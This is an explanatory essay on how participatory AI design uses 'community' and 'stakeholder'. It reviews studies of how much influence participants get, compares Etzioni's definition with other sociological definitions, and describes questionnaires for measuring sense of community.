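# Who counts as a community in participatory AI design

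## How "community" came to mean any set of stakeholders

Participatory AI means involving people other than the developers in decisions about the design, building, testing or governance of an AI system. It grew out of participatory design, a practice rooted in the Scandinavian movement for workplace democracy, where workers claimed a say over the computer systems they would have to use. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), a review of work in human-computer interaction, traces this history and notes that participatory design aimed both to make better products and to address the balance of power between those who design a technology and those who live with the results.

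Machine translation is one example. Translation software learns from large bodies of text, which many African languages lack. In a project that Nekoto and colleagues reported in 2020, speakers of such languages worked with linguists and researchers to collect and annotate text, which made new datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) possible. In a table of participatory initiatives, *The urban right to AI* (2026) lists the project's participants as language communities, researchers and linguists. Linguists take part as experts, though, and the speakers of one language may live in several countries and disagree about most things. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) warns technologists against assuming that language communities have a simple make-up and obvious needs.

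*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an inventory of participatory projects, sets a stricter test. A project counts only if it has a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, the conditions of use or the oversight. User testing that cannot change any decision does not qualify. The test is looser about who the outsiders are, who can be "affected stakeholders, community representatives, or frontline practitioners".

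### A term from business management

When AI researchers do ask who should take part, they usually answer "stakeholders". The management scholar R. Edward Freeman brought that term into the study of organisations in 1984, as a way of thinking about corporate strategy. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) gives stakeholder theory's two definitions. The wide definition includes everyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its purpose. The narrow one includes only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. For a hospital, the narrow definition covers patients, nurses and whoever pays the bills, while the wide one also covers neighbours woken at night by its helicopter.

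AI researchers apply the term "stakeholder" to AI systems instead of firms. They mostly use the wide definition, so a stakeholder in an AI project is anyone who can affect it or be affected by it, whether or not that person knows the other stakeholders.

The idea of involving stakeholders was already familiar to engineers. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) points out that an international standard for systems engineering already defined a stakeholder as a person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. Teams using agile development or user-centred design, the two dominant ways of making software, were also already expected to stay close to customers and users. The wide definition also includes people whom a customer survey would miss. Ajmani and colleagues give the examples of Hollywood writers who went on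 strike over the threat of AI to their jobs, and Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to outsiders in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. They add that the word implies a moral obligation, which a team evades if it leaves a stakeholder out.

Treating a community as a set of stakeholders is also convenient, because a team can list the people or groups with some interest in the system without leaving the office. One healthcare project described in *The Right to AI* (2025) brought in patients, clinicians and ethicists to expose biases in diagnostic tools. Each had an evident interest, and the work could go ahead whether or not the patients had ever met each other. Freeman's definitions cover each person's tie to the organisation but leave out ties among the people themselves. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system faces the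 public. If so, the list is too long to use in full, and the organiser decides whom to leave out.

The terms "community" and "stakeholders" have become nearly interchangeable. Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and United Nations bodies, and concluded that the documents recommend stakeholder involvement as a way to shift attention and agency towards "affected communities". *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) opens its abstract with stakeholders whom AI systems affect and its introduction with members of impacted communities, apparently meaning the same people. Part of the appeal of "community" is probably that it suggests belonging and goodwill, which "stakeholder" does not.

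### Who the communities are

The word often stands for a demographic category. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, uses "community-centred" to describe a series of discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about what they want from language models. The researchers chose the groups. Members of each group share a characteristic, but the groups are so large that most members will never meet. Unlike survey respondents, the participants deliberated together, but they did so in discussions that the researchers arranged.

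*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025) recruited 21 people from a still wider category, covering disability, ill health and access needs, and had them write prompts for image generators on topics they chose. This gave participants more control than a fixed questionnaire would. The study did not require, say, a deaf participant and a participant with chronic pain to know each other or to think of themselves as one group.

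In the name of Meta's Community Alignment dataset, "community" refers to annotators, the people who label data for AI training. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons between chatbot answers, made by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Meta's team balanced the sample by age, gender and ethnicity, and the design did not require annotators to know one another. Strangers are the right people to ask when measuring the spread of opinion. In a companion survey of 15,000 people recruited by the polling firm YouGov, the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of human preferences. This useful finding required a good sample, but the people in it did not have to form a community.

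*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) uses the residents of Kerala, a state in southern India, as an example of both a local community and a group of stakeholders. Residence determines who belongs, and the researchers decide whom to ask. Neighbours may know each other, but Kerala has more than 30 million people, most of whom are strangers to one another. Blind participants in the same work consistently preferred pictures of braille notetakers with braille keyboards, although many real devices have ordinary ones. They did so partly because the braille version fits a shared campaign for public investment in accessible technology. That campaign may reflect ties between them that living in the same region does not create.

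People in smaller places are more likely to know each other. The 21 "community members" in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) were mostly parents in one school district, with some staff. The researchers recruited them for their range of views, and their involvement in the district ranged from none to more than five events in a year. Some may well have known each other, but the study did not depend on it.

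A company's customers can also be a community in this loose sense. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation*, which relays a press release, describes an international group of people who use prosthetic limbs made by Ottobock. "Ambassadors" selected and annotated pictures to show how prosthesis users want to appear in AI-generated images. The group was limited to Ottobock's customers. They might have much to discuss, but buying the same brand of prosthesis does not put them in contact with one another.

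Users sometimes find one another on their own. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) studies a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. Its members joined without being recruited, many after hiding the relationship from friends and family. Of their discussions about support and bonding, the largest share, about 35%, dealt with who they were as a group, and another 23% with reassuring one another. These people have more in common than most of the groups that developers consult as communities.

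Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable is a harder case. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues call it "community-based" in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (2023). Its members are outside experts in fields such as law, education, economic development and criminal justice, mostly from nonprofits and universities. Google's researchers chose them using criteria that included a focus on research and evidence, and paid them for their time. The group met monthly from 2019. A product team would present a tool and the failures it had already found, and the experts would identify further harms and suggest remedies. They had no veto, and the roundtable was not a formal part of the company's AI governance.

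These experts did come to know one another. The organisers distinguished the roundtable from one-off user studies because they wanted lasting relationships, and some members had lived experience of the problems they studied. But the ties grew among professionals after Google had brought them together. The roundtable aimed to "center the voices of historically marginalized groups", yet most people in those groups did not take part and had no say in who did. Google staff and outside participants wrote the evaluation, so its favourable account of mutual learning comes from people with a stake in the programme.

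At the other end of the range, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses "community" for three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States, each with a designated lead who confers with members before rating images on their behalf.

*Participatory AI* (2025) reports a distinction from earlier research between "calculable" publics and self-identified ones, which helps to sort these cases. The annotators in five countries are a calculable public, since an organiser can count and sample them, and the Reddit users are a self-identified one.

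Researchers who want a narrower meaning can choose from several. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) adopts a definition from MacQueen and colleagues, in which members of a community have social ties, share perspectives and have acted together in some place or setting. The communitarian sociologist Amitai Etzioni required a shared identity and emotional bonds among members. Meta's annotators would not meet either definition, and neither would the population of Kerala as a whole.

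### How much the participants decided

Delgado and colleagues gathered 80 research papers that described building an AI system with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. They placed each project on a scale of four modes of participation. In the lowest, consultation, people state their preferences. In the second, inclusion, they deliberate over options that others have set. In the third, collaboration, they work with the project team on candidate designs. In the highest, ownership, they shape the process and decide the outcome.

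Most projects gave participants little influence. All 80 let them influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds, and eight let them influence the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as interviews, surveys and role play to draw out people's preferences or values, 57 met their participants once. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", one interviewee admitted, adding that it was better than nothing. No project let participants rule out AI altogether, but a project that ended without an AI system would probably not have been included in the set.

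Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects in the review, and in 47 they based the choice on a person's or group's presumed background. One interviewee's method was to "just talk to some of your friends". Only six projects built a relationship with an existing group and let it help identify participants. When time was short, teams used stand-ins: educators for children, trained actors for patients, and employees of a technology company for the demographic groups they came from.

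These figures are now dated, and they cover only papers that were published in computing venues by 2023 and used the vocabulary of participation. They still circulate. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, refers to "a recent review of 80 participatory AI initiatives", almost certainly this one. The number's appearance in newer writing is therefore not evidence of a second, independent finding.

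Newer evidence from industry is no more encouraging. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 AI practitioners about a specific system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. End users took part in 58% of the projects and domain experts in 23%. Only 11% of respondents had involved people who were affected by the system but did not use it, although 32% said there were such people. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said the system affected it. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether the team involved that group. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives together with its users or with others it affected. Most respondents came through an online recruitment platform, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the practitioners' own answers show a wide gap between who was affected and who was involved.

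Lupetti and colleagues reviewed 26 papers, published between 2019 and 2025, that combined participatory AI with the aim of justice. The largest group described researchers and participants exchanging information to guide the design, while five papers attempted or argued for equal partnership. Even in this research, participants seldom came from organisations that a community itself runs. The reviewers single out an exception in San Diego, where residents organised themselves to demand a role in overseeing the city's urban technology. The reviewers argue that such groups matter because they can contest and refuse, which an individual invited to a workshop cannot do.

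Of the 131 projects in Mushkani's inventory, 39 are community-led and only six are public consultations. The number of consultations is low largely because Mushkani excluded projects in which participants had no influence over decisions. The inventory is good evidence that projects with real influence exist, but it cannot show how common they are compared with projects without it, and Mushkani does not present it as a census.

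The sources agree that participants rarely work on the model itself. In Mushkani's collection, participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in evaluation in 57, but they took part in model training in only 16 and model development in nine. In the justice-oriented papers, people mostly take part early, to define the problem, while at companies they mostly take part late, to test a prototype. None of the later studies repeats the 2023 count on new papers, so it isn't known whether the share of projects that only consult participants has fallen. Organisers still seem to choose the participants and keep the larger decisions for themselves, at least in industry.

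### Three questions, and what vagueness costs

In *Considering "Community"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia called "community" a vague term, "albeit en vogue". Replying to an article by Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman on bringing communities into AI, the professor argued that anyone who uses the word should specify who they mean, who is convening that community, and in what way.

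The comment's own example is the student body of a university. Universities use plagiarism detectors, proctoring software and predictive advising systems on students, who often don't know about them and have no way to refuse. However well students organise, they have little say over these systems. The comment proposes a student technology council, a small group that represents the student body and takes part in decisions about which technology the university buys and how it uses it.

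The three questions are an improvement because they make the organiser's role explicit. They are easy to answer for Meta's dataset, for which Meta brought together annotators in five countries by balanced sampling. But a group can have clear answers to all three and still be a list of stakeholders, because the questions don't cover whether its members have anything to do with one another. The comment itself applies "community" to an entire student body, in which some students are close but many share little beyond a campus network.

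The harm comes when someone later cites the consultation. The OECD essay warns that "We consulted the community" gets used as a justification for deployment even when the people consulted have no authority over what the system becomes. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a team invites twenty people from its stakeholder list. Each speaks only for themselves, and perhaps signs a form agreeing to take part in a study. The write-up reports that "the community" took part, and a buyer or an official then takes twenty people's separate opinions as the consent of thousands.

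To consent, as Ajmani and colleagues use the term, a person must have enough information to decide and be free to refuse. A workshop participant can consent for themselves in this sense, but to consent for others they would need a mandate, meaning that those others have authorized them to speak or decide. People who have never conferred with one another cannot give that mandate, and the developer cannot give it by inviting someone to take part. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a partial safeguard, a ledger of contributions in which experts and intermediaries must declare their role, so that nobody mistakes a proxy for the people the system affects.

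The OECD essay describes a project with shared authority, in which a team from New York University and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi. Community governance councils are meant to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment. The essay calls such projects early experiments and acknowledges that gender, age and ethnicity still affect how much influence people have in them. But a council of this kind can still say no after the launch, and its refusal would have an effect.

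A false claim of consent can also displace a true one. Delgado and colleagues warn that pseudo-participation may prevent more meaningful forms of participation. For example, when an association that does speak for its members raises objections, the developer might respond that it has already heard from the community.

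## What the narrow definition requires

Sociologists have complained for decades that nobody can define "community", but Amitai Etzioni argues in *Creating good communities and good societies* (2000) that this is no reason to stop using the word. In the 1970s, Colin Bell and Howard Newby reported that more than ninety definitions had nothing in common except that they were about people, and Margaret Stacey proposed dropping the term. Etzioni quotes all three and replies that nobody can define a chair precisely either, since people also sit on benches and beds, yet no one proposes to give up that word.

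Etzioni's own definition, from his 1996 book *The New Golden Rule*, requires a community to meet two conditions. It must have "a web of affect-laden relationships among a group of individuals". Its members must also have a measure of commitment to shared values, norms and meanings, and to a shared history and identity. The short names for these conditions are "mutual emotional investment" and "shared identity".

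Etzioni wrote this as a communitarian. Communitarianism is a family of views in political philosophy that treats people's ties to their communities as central to who they are and what they owe. Etzioni's encyclopedia entries titled *Communitarianism* trace the word to 1841 and the modern debate to the 1980s, when Charles Taylor, Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer criticised liberal philosophers for neglecting how much society shapes individuals. In 1990 Etzioni and others founded a "responsive" school, which seeks to balance individual rights with social responsibilities.

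This school wanted members of a community, such as neighbours, colleagues and fellow worshippers, to hold one another to shared norms so that the state would have less to enforce. The definition therefore requires both emotional bonds, which make members care about one another's approval, and shared values, which determine what they approve of. Etzioni (2014), in *Communitarianism revisited*, compares social pressure to a pipeline and norms to what flows through it.

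### A web of relationships

"Affect-laden" means charged with emotion. Etzioni contrasts such bonds with relationships in which people treat each other only as a means to an end, as a passenger might treat a taxi driver. The emotions need not all be warm. Two cousins who have argued about the chapel roof for twenty years may be more invested in each other than neighbours who only greet each other. Etzioni's definition doesn't specify how much conflict a community contains, provided that the bonds and shared values keep it within limits.

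Etzioni requires these relationships to "crisscross and reinforce one another", and he rules out groups whose ties are merely one-on-one or chainlike. Suppose six people, A to F, form a chain in which A is close to B, B is close to C, and so on up to F. Each of the five friendships may be deep. But A has no feelings about F, and if C moves away, A and B lose their only link to D, E and F. If B and C fall out, nobody is close to both of them.

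Suppose A and C, B and D, C and E, and D and F also become friends. If C leaves, the friendship between B and D keeps the other five connected. If B and C fall out, A and D care about both of them and have a reason to help them make up. In this way the extra ties reinforce the original ones, and they also let news, help and disapproval spread through the group by several routes.

A group also fails the condition if its members are all close to the same person but not to each other. For example, a caseworker at a charity may have forty clients who are fond of her and whom she cares about, but if the clients have never met, they have no feelings about one another. A developer who recruits these clients through her is therefore not recruiting a community in the narrow sense.

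The web of relationships does not have to connect every pair of members. In a village of 500 people, nobody is close to all 499 others. Etzioni says that the number of people anyone can bond with is severely limited, so a community of any size has to consist of overlapping circles. He doesn't say how much they must overlap.

He distinguishes communities from friendships. The longer of his encyclopedia entries treats sharing a car to work or having friends over as something small groups of friends do. Communities need wider webs of relationships, which form in places such as school halls, parks and plazas, where people also meet those they did not invite.

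Members don't have to live near one another. Etzioni counts ethnic, professional and gay communities whose members are scattered among non-members, and notes that such communities often centre on a place of worship, a hiring hall, a bar or a social club. An online forum could qualify too. Members of the Reddit forum for people with AI companions reassure one another, but that forms a web of relationships only if the same people interact repeatedly. Counting discussion topics cannot establish whether they do.

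### A shared culture

The other condition covers values (what members think good), norms (how they expect one another to behave) and meanings (what things stand for among them). Braille had a meaning of this kind for the blind participants who preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, and a sighted designer might have missed it.

*Sense of Community*, a theory published in 1986 by the psychologists McMillan and Chavis, holds that people can share a history they took no part in, provided they identify with it. For example, someone who joins a deaf club at thirty can come to regard its old fight for a sign-language school as part of their own past. Shared identity requires more than a shared history, because members also have to think of themselves as one group.

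"A measure of commitment" is a weaker requirement than agreement. Members can dissent, so a congregation whose younger members want to rewrite the rules is still a community. The culture can also change through what Etzioni calls moral dialogue, in which people argue about their values as well as about facts. His example is American attitudes to race, marriage and the environment, which changed a good deal within a few decades.

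Etzioni's wording of this condition varies. *Affective Bonds and Moral Norms* (Etzioni, 2005) requires only shared values and norms, leaving out history and identity. The shorter of his encyclopedia entries mentions history and identity but leaves out values. The difference matters for young groups, since a new forum may have many norms but almost no history. His entry in *The Encyclopedia of Political Thought* (2015), which the website LittleSis reposts, returns to the full list. The full list is the safest to use because he used it over the longest period.

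Meeting both conditions does not make a group good. Etzioni imagines a community whose members unanimously agree to lynch strangers who stray onto their land, and says their agreement would not make the lynching right.

Etzioni also concedes that every community excludes people, because people can bond with only so many others and bond more easily with those who resemble them. Bonds also take time to form, so membership cannot turn over too quickly. (The political theorist Iris Marion Young made exclusion central to her critique of community as an ideal.) Etzioni argues that good communities may limit their membership, but not by race, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. A group that breaks this rule can still be a community by his definition, though not a good one. A developer who establishes that a group meets the definition therefore knows how its members are related, but still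 has to find out whom they exclude.

### Having one without the other

A group can meet either condition without meeting the other, which gives four possibilities.

| | Members are emotionally invested in one another | Members are not emotionally invested in one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Members share an identity** | A local chapter of the Masons | People who give their national identity as Welsh in the census |
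| **Members do not share an identity** | A mixed hospital ward team | A stakeholder panel |

Etzioni himself uses the Masons as an example in his longer encyclopedia entry. He writes that members of a local chapter care about one another and reinforce each other's conservative views, and that members of New York City's Reform Clubs do the same for liberal views. He also names city neighbourhoods built on ethnic ties, such as Korea Town in Los Angeles. He presents these as familiar cases and cites no study of them. A particular Masonic chapter might now be only a mailing list, so anyone relying on the example would need to check that chapter.

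More than a million people give their national identity as Welsh in the census of England and Wales. Many of them share a history, songs and strong views about the Welsh language, even if they don't speak it. But they are mostly strangers, and no web of relationships connects them all. Other census categories lack even a shared identity. Few people aged 65 to 74, for example, think of their age band as a group with its own history and norms. A team that recruits "the older community" from an age band has found people with neither a web of relationships nor a shared identity.

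Etzioni is cautious about calling groups spread over large distances communities. In the 2005 article, he says it may be "a rhetorical exaggeration" to speak of a worldwide Jewish community, although he thinks bonds across borders are growing. He applies the term more readily to nations. He says West Germans paid hundreds of billions of dollars to rebuild East Germany because East Germans belonged to the German community.

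The West German taxpayers are a difficult case for the definition because they made a real sacrifice for people they had never met. A shared identity can evidently produce something like care without any personal tie. That care still doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires relationships among individuals, because goodwill towards fellow citizens in general is not a relationship with any of them. The strict reading is more useful for choosing participants. If national feeling counted as emotional investment, almost any national population would be a community, and the word would no longer help anyone decide whom to involve.

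The hospital ward team is the opposite case. Its nurses, doctors, physiotherapists and porters may have worked nights together for years and gone to one another's weddings. They belong to different professions, each with its own training and rules, and may come from different countries and follow different religions. They are all committed to their patients, but so are the staff of every other ward, so this commitment does not give the team an identity of its own.

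Such a team may not stay in that position for long, because people who care about one another and spend time together begin to have a history. McMillan and Chavis describe how this could happen in a university dormitory's basketball team. The players are strangers when they answer a notice. They practise together, win, are congratulated, and then buy matching shirts and shoes. By the end, the team has its own symbols and status.

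One of the two conditions can also weaken while the other persists. McMillan and Chavis, drawing on earlier research, describe the Israeli kibbutzim, collective settlements whose founders shared a vision of a society based on caring instead of capitalism. As the settlements grew richer and more specialised, the founding values weakened, and social ties replaced them as the main thing holding members together. The members kept some of their shared identity because they still had a history to be proud of.

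A stakeholder panel, such as the patients, clinicians and ethicists who looked for biases in diagnostic tools, typically begins with neither. It may be what a project needs, since people with different interests notice different faults. If the panel meets for years, its members may become attached to each other, as the experts at Google's roundtable did.

The table simplifies by treating each condition as something a group either meets or fails. In the 2005 article, Etzioni asks whether communities are forming across national borders. He says that few cross-border groups may qualify if a group either is a community or isn't, but that some measure of community plainly exists among them if it is a matter of degree. He leans towards degrees but gives no cut-off, so a project that needs a yes or no has to set its own. Scales that psychologists have developed to measure people's sense of community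 can help with this.

### Where other definitions draw the line

The German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies drew the classic distinction in 1887 between *Gemeinschaft*, usually translated as "community", and *Gesellschaft*, "society" or "association". People in a Gemeinschaft belong together through kinship, neighbourhood or friendship, and value the relationship for its own sake. People in a Gesellschaft deal with one another for some further purpose, as buyers and sellers do.

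Tönnies's first example of Gemeinschaft was a mother and her child. Etzioni's definition excludes them because two people can have only a one-on-one tie. It includes some groups that Tönnies would have classed as Gesellschaft, such as a professional association whose members joined for their careers and later came to care about one another. Etzioni's definition is more useful for choosing participants in an AI project, since many of the groups a developer could approach began as associations with a purpose.

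McMillan and Chavis define a feeling, the sense of community, and their theory has four elements:

- *Membership* is the feeling of belonging, and it depends on boundaries that separate members from outsiders.
- *Influence* runs both ways, so that members feel they matter to the group and the group can sway its members.
- *Fulfilment of needs* means that members expect to get something from belonging, such as status, safety or help.
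- *Shared emotional connection* comes from a common history, time spent together and important events that members went through together.

They suggest that shared emotional connection is "the definitive element for true community", and they trace it to Gemeinschaft. This is close to Etzioni's view, but they start from what a person feels, so they can include groups that have no web of relationships. They discuss a national Black community in the United States, held together by a spiritual bond that its members called "soul". Millions of people could feel that bond without knowing one another. Etzioni would recognise their shared identity but would also look for relationships among them.

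McMillan and Chavis's theory is stricter than Etzioni's about power because it includes members' influence. A religious settlement whose elders make every decision could still have the close bonds and strong common culture that Etzioni requires. But its ordinary members might have little influence, and so a weaker sense of community. McMillan and Chavis also use youth gangs as an example, and they agree with Etzioni that a community need not be benign.

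Public health researchers instead asked people what "community" meant to them. In *What is community?*, MacQueen, McLellan and colleagues (2001) wanted to support collaboration between researchers and communities in HIV vaccine trials. Their interviewees included 25 African Americans in Durham, North Carolina, 26 gay men in San Francisco and 25 people in Philadelphia who injected drugs. They based their definition, which includes social ties, shared perspectives and joint action, on the interviews. The interviewees stressed different parts of it. *What is community?* concludes that people from different backgrounds defined community similarly but experienced it differently.

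The interviews are good evidence of how Americans in quite different circumstances use the word "community". We can't tell from them which groups a developer ought to treat as communities, because people may use the word in the same way and still apply it to too many groups.

MacQueen and colleagues' definition admits groups that Etzioni's leaves out. Tenants who know each other by sight, agree that the lifts are dangerous and march on the landlord's office have the social ties, common view and joint action it requires. They need not be fond of each other or share any history beyond the lifts. But MacQueen and colleagues require joint action, and Etzioni does not. A close-knit congregation meets this requirement by worshipping together, but a scattered family of exiles who write to one another constantly and never do anything as a group might not.

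This definition is still common in health research. *Insights from the development of an online toolkit*, a paper on substance use research in the south-western borderlands of the United States, quotes it as the usual one and gives two alternatives. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepts a geographic area, a group with shared interests, or a feeling of teamwork and fellowship. Some researchers argue that shared identity should matter more than geography. By the CDC's definition, the people of Kerala are a community because they live in the same area, and Ottobock's customers would be one if they shared a single interest.

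A definition much nearer to Etzioni's comes from the same field. *Community-Based Participatory Research*, an account of lessons from research centres for children's environmental health, treats a community as a "unit of identity" whose members identify with one another and feel an emotional connection. They also share symbols, values, norms and interests, and are committed to meeting each other's needs. This definition covers identity and emotional investment, and adds practical help. But its examples include any family or social network, and it doesn't require the ties between members to cross. It could therefore include a chain of acquaintances who felt connected, which Etzioni would exclude.

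In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, the AI researchers Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell widen the public health definition of community. They define a community as a group of people with social ties who live in the same place, share a religious or ethnic identity, or practise solidarity and respond to one another's needs. They want developers to build trust through long relationships with communities, and they draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others.

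Etzioni requires both a common culture and emotional bonds, while Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell require social ties and any one of three bases, which they join with "or". The ward team qualifies through solidarity, and acquaintances of the same religion qualify through identity even if they care little for one another. A sample of strangers still doesn't qualify, because they have no social ties. This definition would suit a developer who worries more about overlooking a group than about including a loosely connected one.

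Their account also describes African communities in general as having communal living and shared values, in contrast to more individualistic and competitive Western societies. A developer should be careful not to infer from this that the people in one district of Nairobi or Windhoek know and care about one another. Doing so would repeat the mistake of treating a population category as a community.

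The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, whose account of personhood Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell adopt, offers a pairing that resembles Etzioni's more closely. In his work on African ethics, Metz says communal relationships combine identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as a "we" and pursue common ends. They show solidarity when they care about each other's lives and help for the other person's sake. Metz is describing how people should treat one another, whereas Etzioni aims to describe groups that exist, including bad ones. Two people can also meet Metz's conditions, so his account includes the friendships that Etzioni's web excludes.

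The definition of a community as a shared identity combined with a web of emotional investment is best credited to Etzioni rather than to any AI researcher. Anyone who applies it to an AI project is borrowing from sociology and should expect to justify doing so. The main argument in its favour is that it distinguishes between people resembling each other and people mattering to each other, which a developer could easily confuse.

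### Whether communities are coercive by definition

In a 1995 article, the sociologist David Pearson added the harsher requirement that a group must be able to extract a measure of compliance from its members to count as a community. Communities are "necessarily, indeed by definition, coercive as well as moral", he wrote, because they threaten members with sanctions if they stray and offer them certainty and stability if they don't. Etzioni quotes this directly after his own definition in his shorter encyclopedia entry and does not dispute it there.

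He does reply to other critics who make similar charges. As early as 1990, in *Partisan Review*, he rejected the view that every community's voice is coercive and distinguished three kinds of community. In a coercive community, the state imposes the values. In a "Salem-like" one, named after the town of the witch trials, a tight group imposes them through fear, humiliation and isolation. In a responsive community, members affirm the values because they find them compelling.

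Etzioni later argues that social pressure leaves the final decision to the individual. In the 2014 article, he compares a sign telling drivers not even to think about parking in a hospital's fire lane with a steel barrier or a tow truck. A driver can ignore the sign. Similarly, a person can defy the neighbours and accept the social consequences, a choice that someone in a prison cell does not have. He notes in the 2015 entry that innovators and leaders of social change have always defied such pressure.

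Pearson and Etzioni disagree partly about words. Pearson calls a threat of sanctions coercive, while Etzioni reserves the term for force that removes the choice. Both accept that communities punish people who break their norms. But Etzioni's own Salem example makes his distinction hard to defend. Someone shunned by the whole town has not been physically forced to do anything, yet he puts that town in a different class from the responsive community. The severity of the consequences must therefore matter, as well as whether disobedience is possible.

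Etzioni comes close to admitting this in the 2015 entry. He grants that a "total" community, the only one its members have, can drive them to conform, but argues that such communities are rare in modern societies, where most people belong to several. In his example, a woman whose colleagues pressure her to give blood or serve in a soup kitchen can put more energy into her writers' group or church.

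That is a fair reply for people with other places to go. It is weaker for a recent migrant whose job, flat and friends all come through one congregation, or for a deaf person in a town with a single signing club. Pearson's claim is too strong as a definition, since a choir can be a community even though it can do little to punish a member who strays. But it works very well as a warning about the harm closeness can do in some communities, which may include those that developers most want to hear from.

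Research on groups supports part of the warning. McMillan and Chavis report that members of more cohesive groups are under more pressure to conform, and that some of this pressure comes from the members themselves, who want confirmation that others see the world as they do. Twenty members of a close community may therefore give the same answer about an AI system without anyone bullying them into it, but a developer still should not count their answers as twenty independent opinions.

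## Testing whether a group is a community

Before calling a group a community, a project team can ask its members a few questions to check whether they share an identity and are emotionally invested in one another. The procedure below combines questionnaires from psychology with a sociological method for counting relationships.

1. Ask each person which groups they belong to, and see whether they name this one without prompting.
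2. Ask each person whom in the group they care about, by name.
3. Count the pairs of people who named each other.
4. Find out whether the group existed before the project and whether it would carry on afterwards.

The wording of the opening question matters because people often agree out of politeness. Suppose a hospital invites twelve people with diabetes to test a chatbot. If a researcher asks whether they feel part of the diabetes community, several will probably say yes. But if the researcher asks which groups they belong to, they might name a mosque or a running club and never mention diabetes.

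DePaul University's *Sense of Community Scale Directions* let researchers either choose one group for everybody to rate or have each respondent name their own. Answers about a single group are easier to compare, so researchers who use Community Science's *Sense of Community Index 2 (SCI-2)* (2018) have to specify the community instead of asking about "your community". But specifying a community assumes that there is one. A team can avoid this assumption by first asking people to name their own community, and giving out a questionnaire about the group only if enough of them name it.

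To test whether members care about one another, the team should ask each member for names, with a question such as "Whom here would you visit in hospital?" A general question like "Do members look out for one another?" is easier to answer generously. The team should collect the answers in private and publish only totals, so that nobody finds out that no one named them. A tie should count only when two people name each other, because emotional investment has to be mutual. If everyone names a popular organiser who names only two of them back, only two of the organiser's ties count.

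Old minutes, photographs or message threads can show that a group existed before the project. To judge whether the group would last, the team can ask who would book the room if the funding stopped. A new group can still be a community, since strangers can become close, as the dormitory basketball team did. But if a group has never met without its organiser, the team can't yet know whether it can.

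Members' plans help predict whether they will stay. Stevens, Jason and Ferrari (2011), in *Measurement Performance of the Sense of Community Index in Substance Abuse Recovery*, studied 662 residents of Oxford Houses, self-governed homes shared by about eight people recovering from addiction. Residents were more likely to remain over the following months if living there was important to them and they expected to stay a long time. Knowing their neighbours and being known by them made no significant difference. A team that counts social ties should also ask people whether they intend to leave.

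### Questionnaires about the sense of community

Psychologists have developed several questionnaires from McMillan and Chavis's theory that a sense of community consists of membership, influence, fulfilled needs and emotional connection. The best known is the Sense of Community Index, which dates from 1990. Community Science, a research organisation, publishes a longer revision. *Validation of A Brief Sense of Community Scale* (Peterson, Speer and McMillan, 2008) introduced a shorter alternative with new items, most of them written by McMillan.

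| | Sense of Community Index | Sense of Community Index 2 | Brief Sense of Community Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| **Answers** | True or false | Four options, from "not at all" to "completely" | Five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
| **Score** | Total from 0 to 12 | Total from 0 to 72 | Average from 1 to 5 |
| **Reliability of the whole** | 0.77 (Stevens and colleagues) | 0.94 (Community Science) | 0.92 (Peterson and colleagues) |
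| **Reliability of the four parts** | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.79 to 0.86 | 0.77 to 0.94 |

The reliability figures are values of Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. Researchers usually want at least 0.70.

The original index meets that standard as a whole, but its four parts do not. Stevens and colleagues tested whether the answers fell into the four groups that the theory predicts, and found three different groups instead. Newer versions have the same problem. *Sense of community index scale* describes a Chinese adaptation for older people in which "I get along well with my neighbors" moved from emotional connection to membership. A team therefore shouldn't report a separate score for emotional connection from the original index, even though that is the score it would most want.

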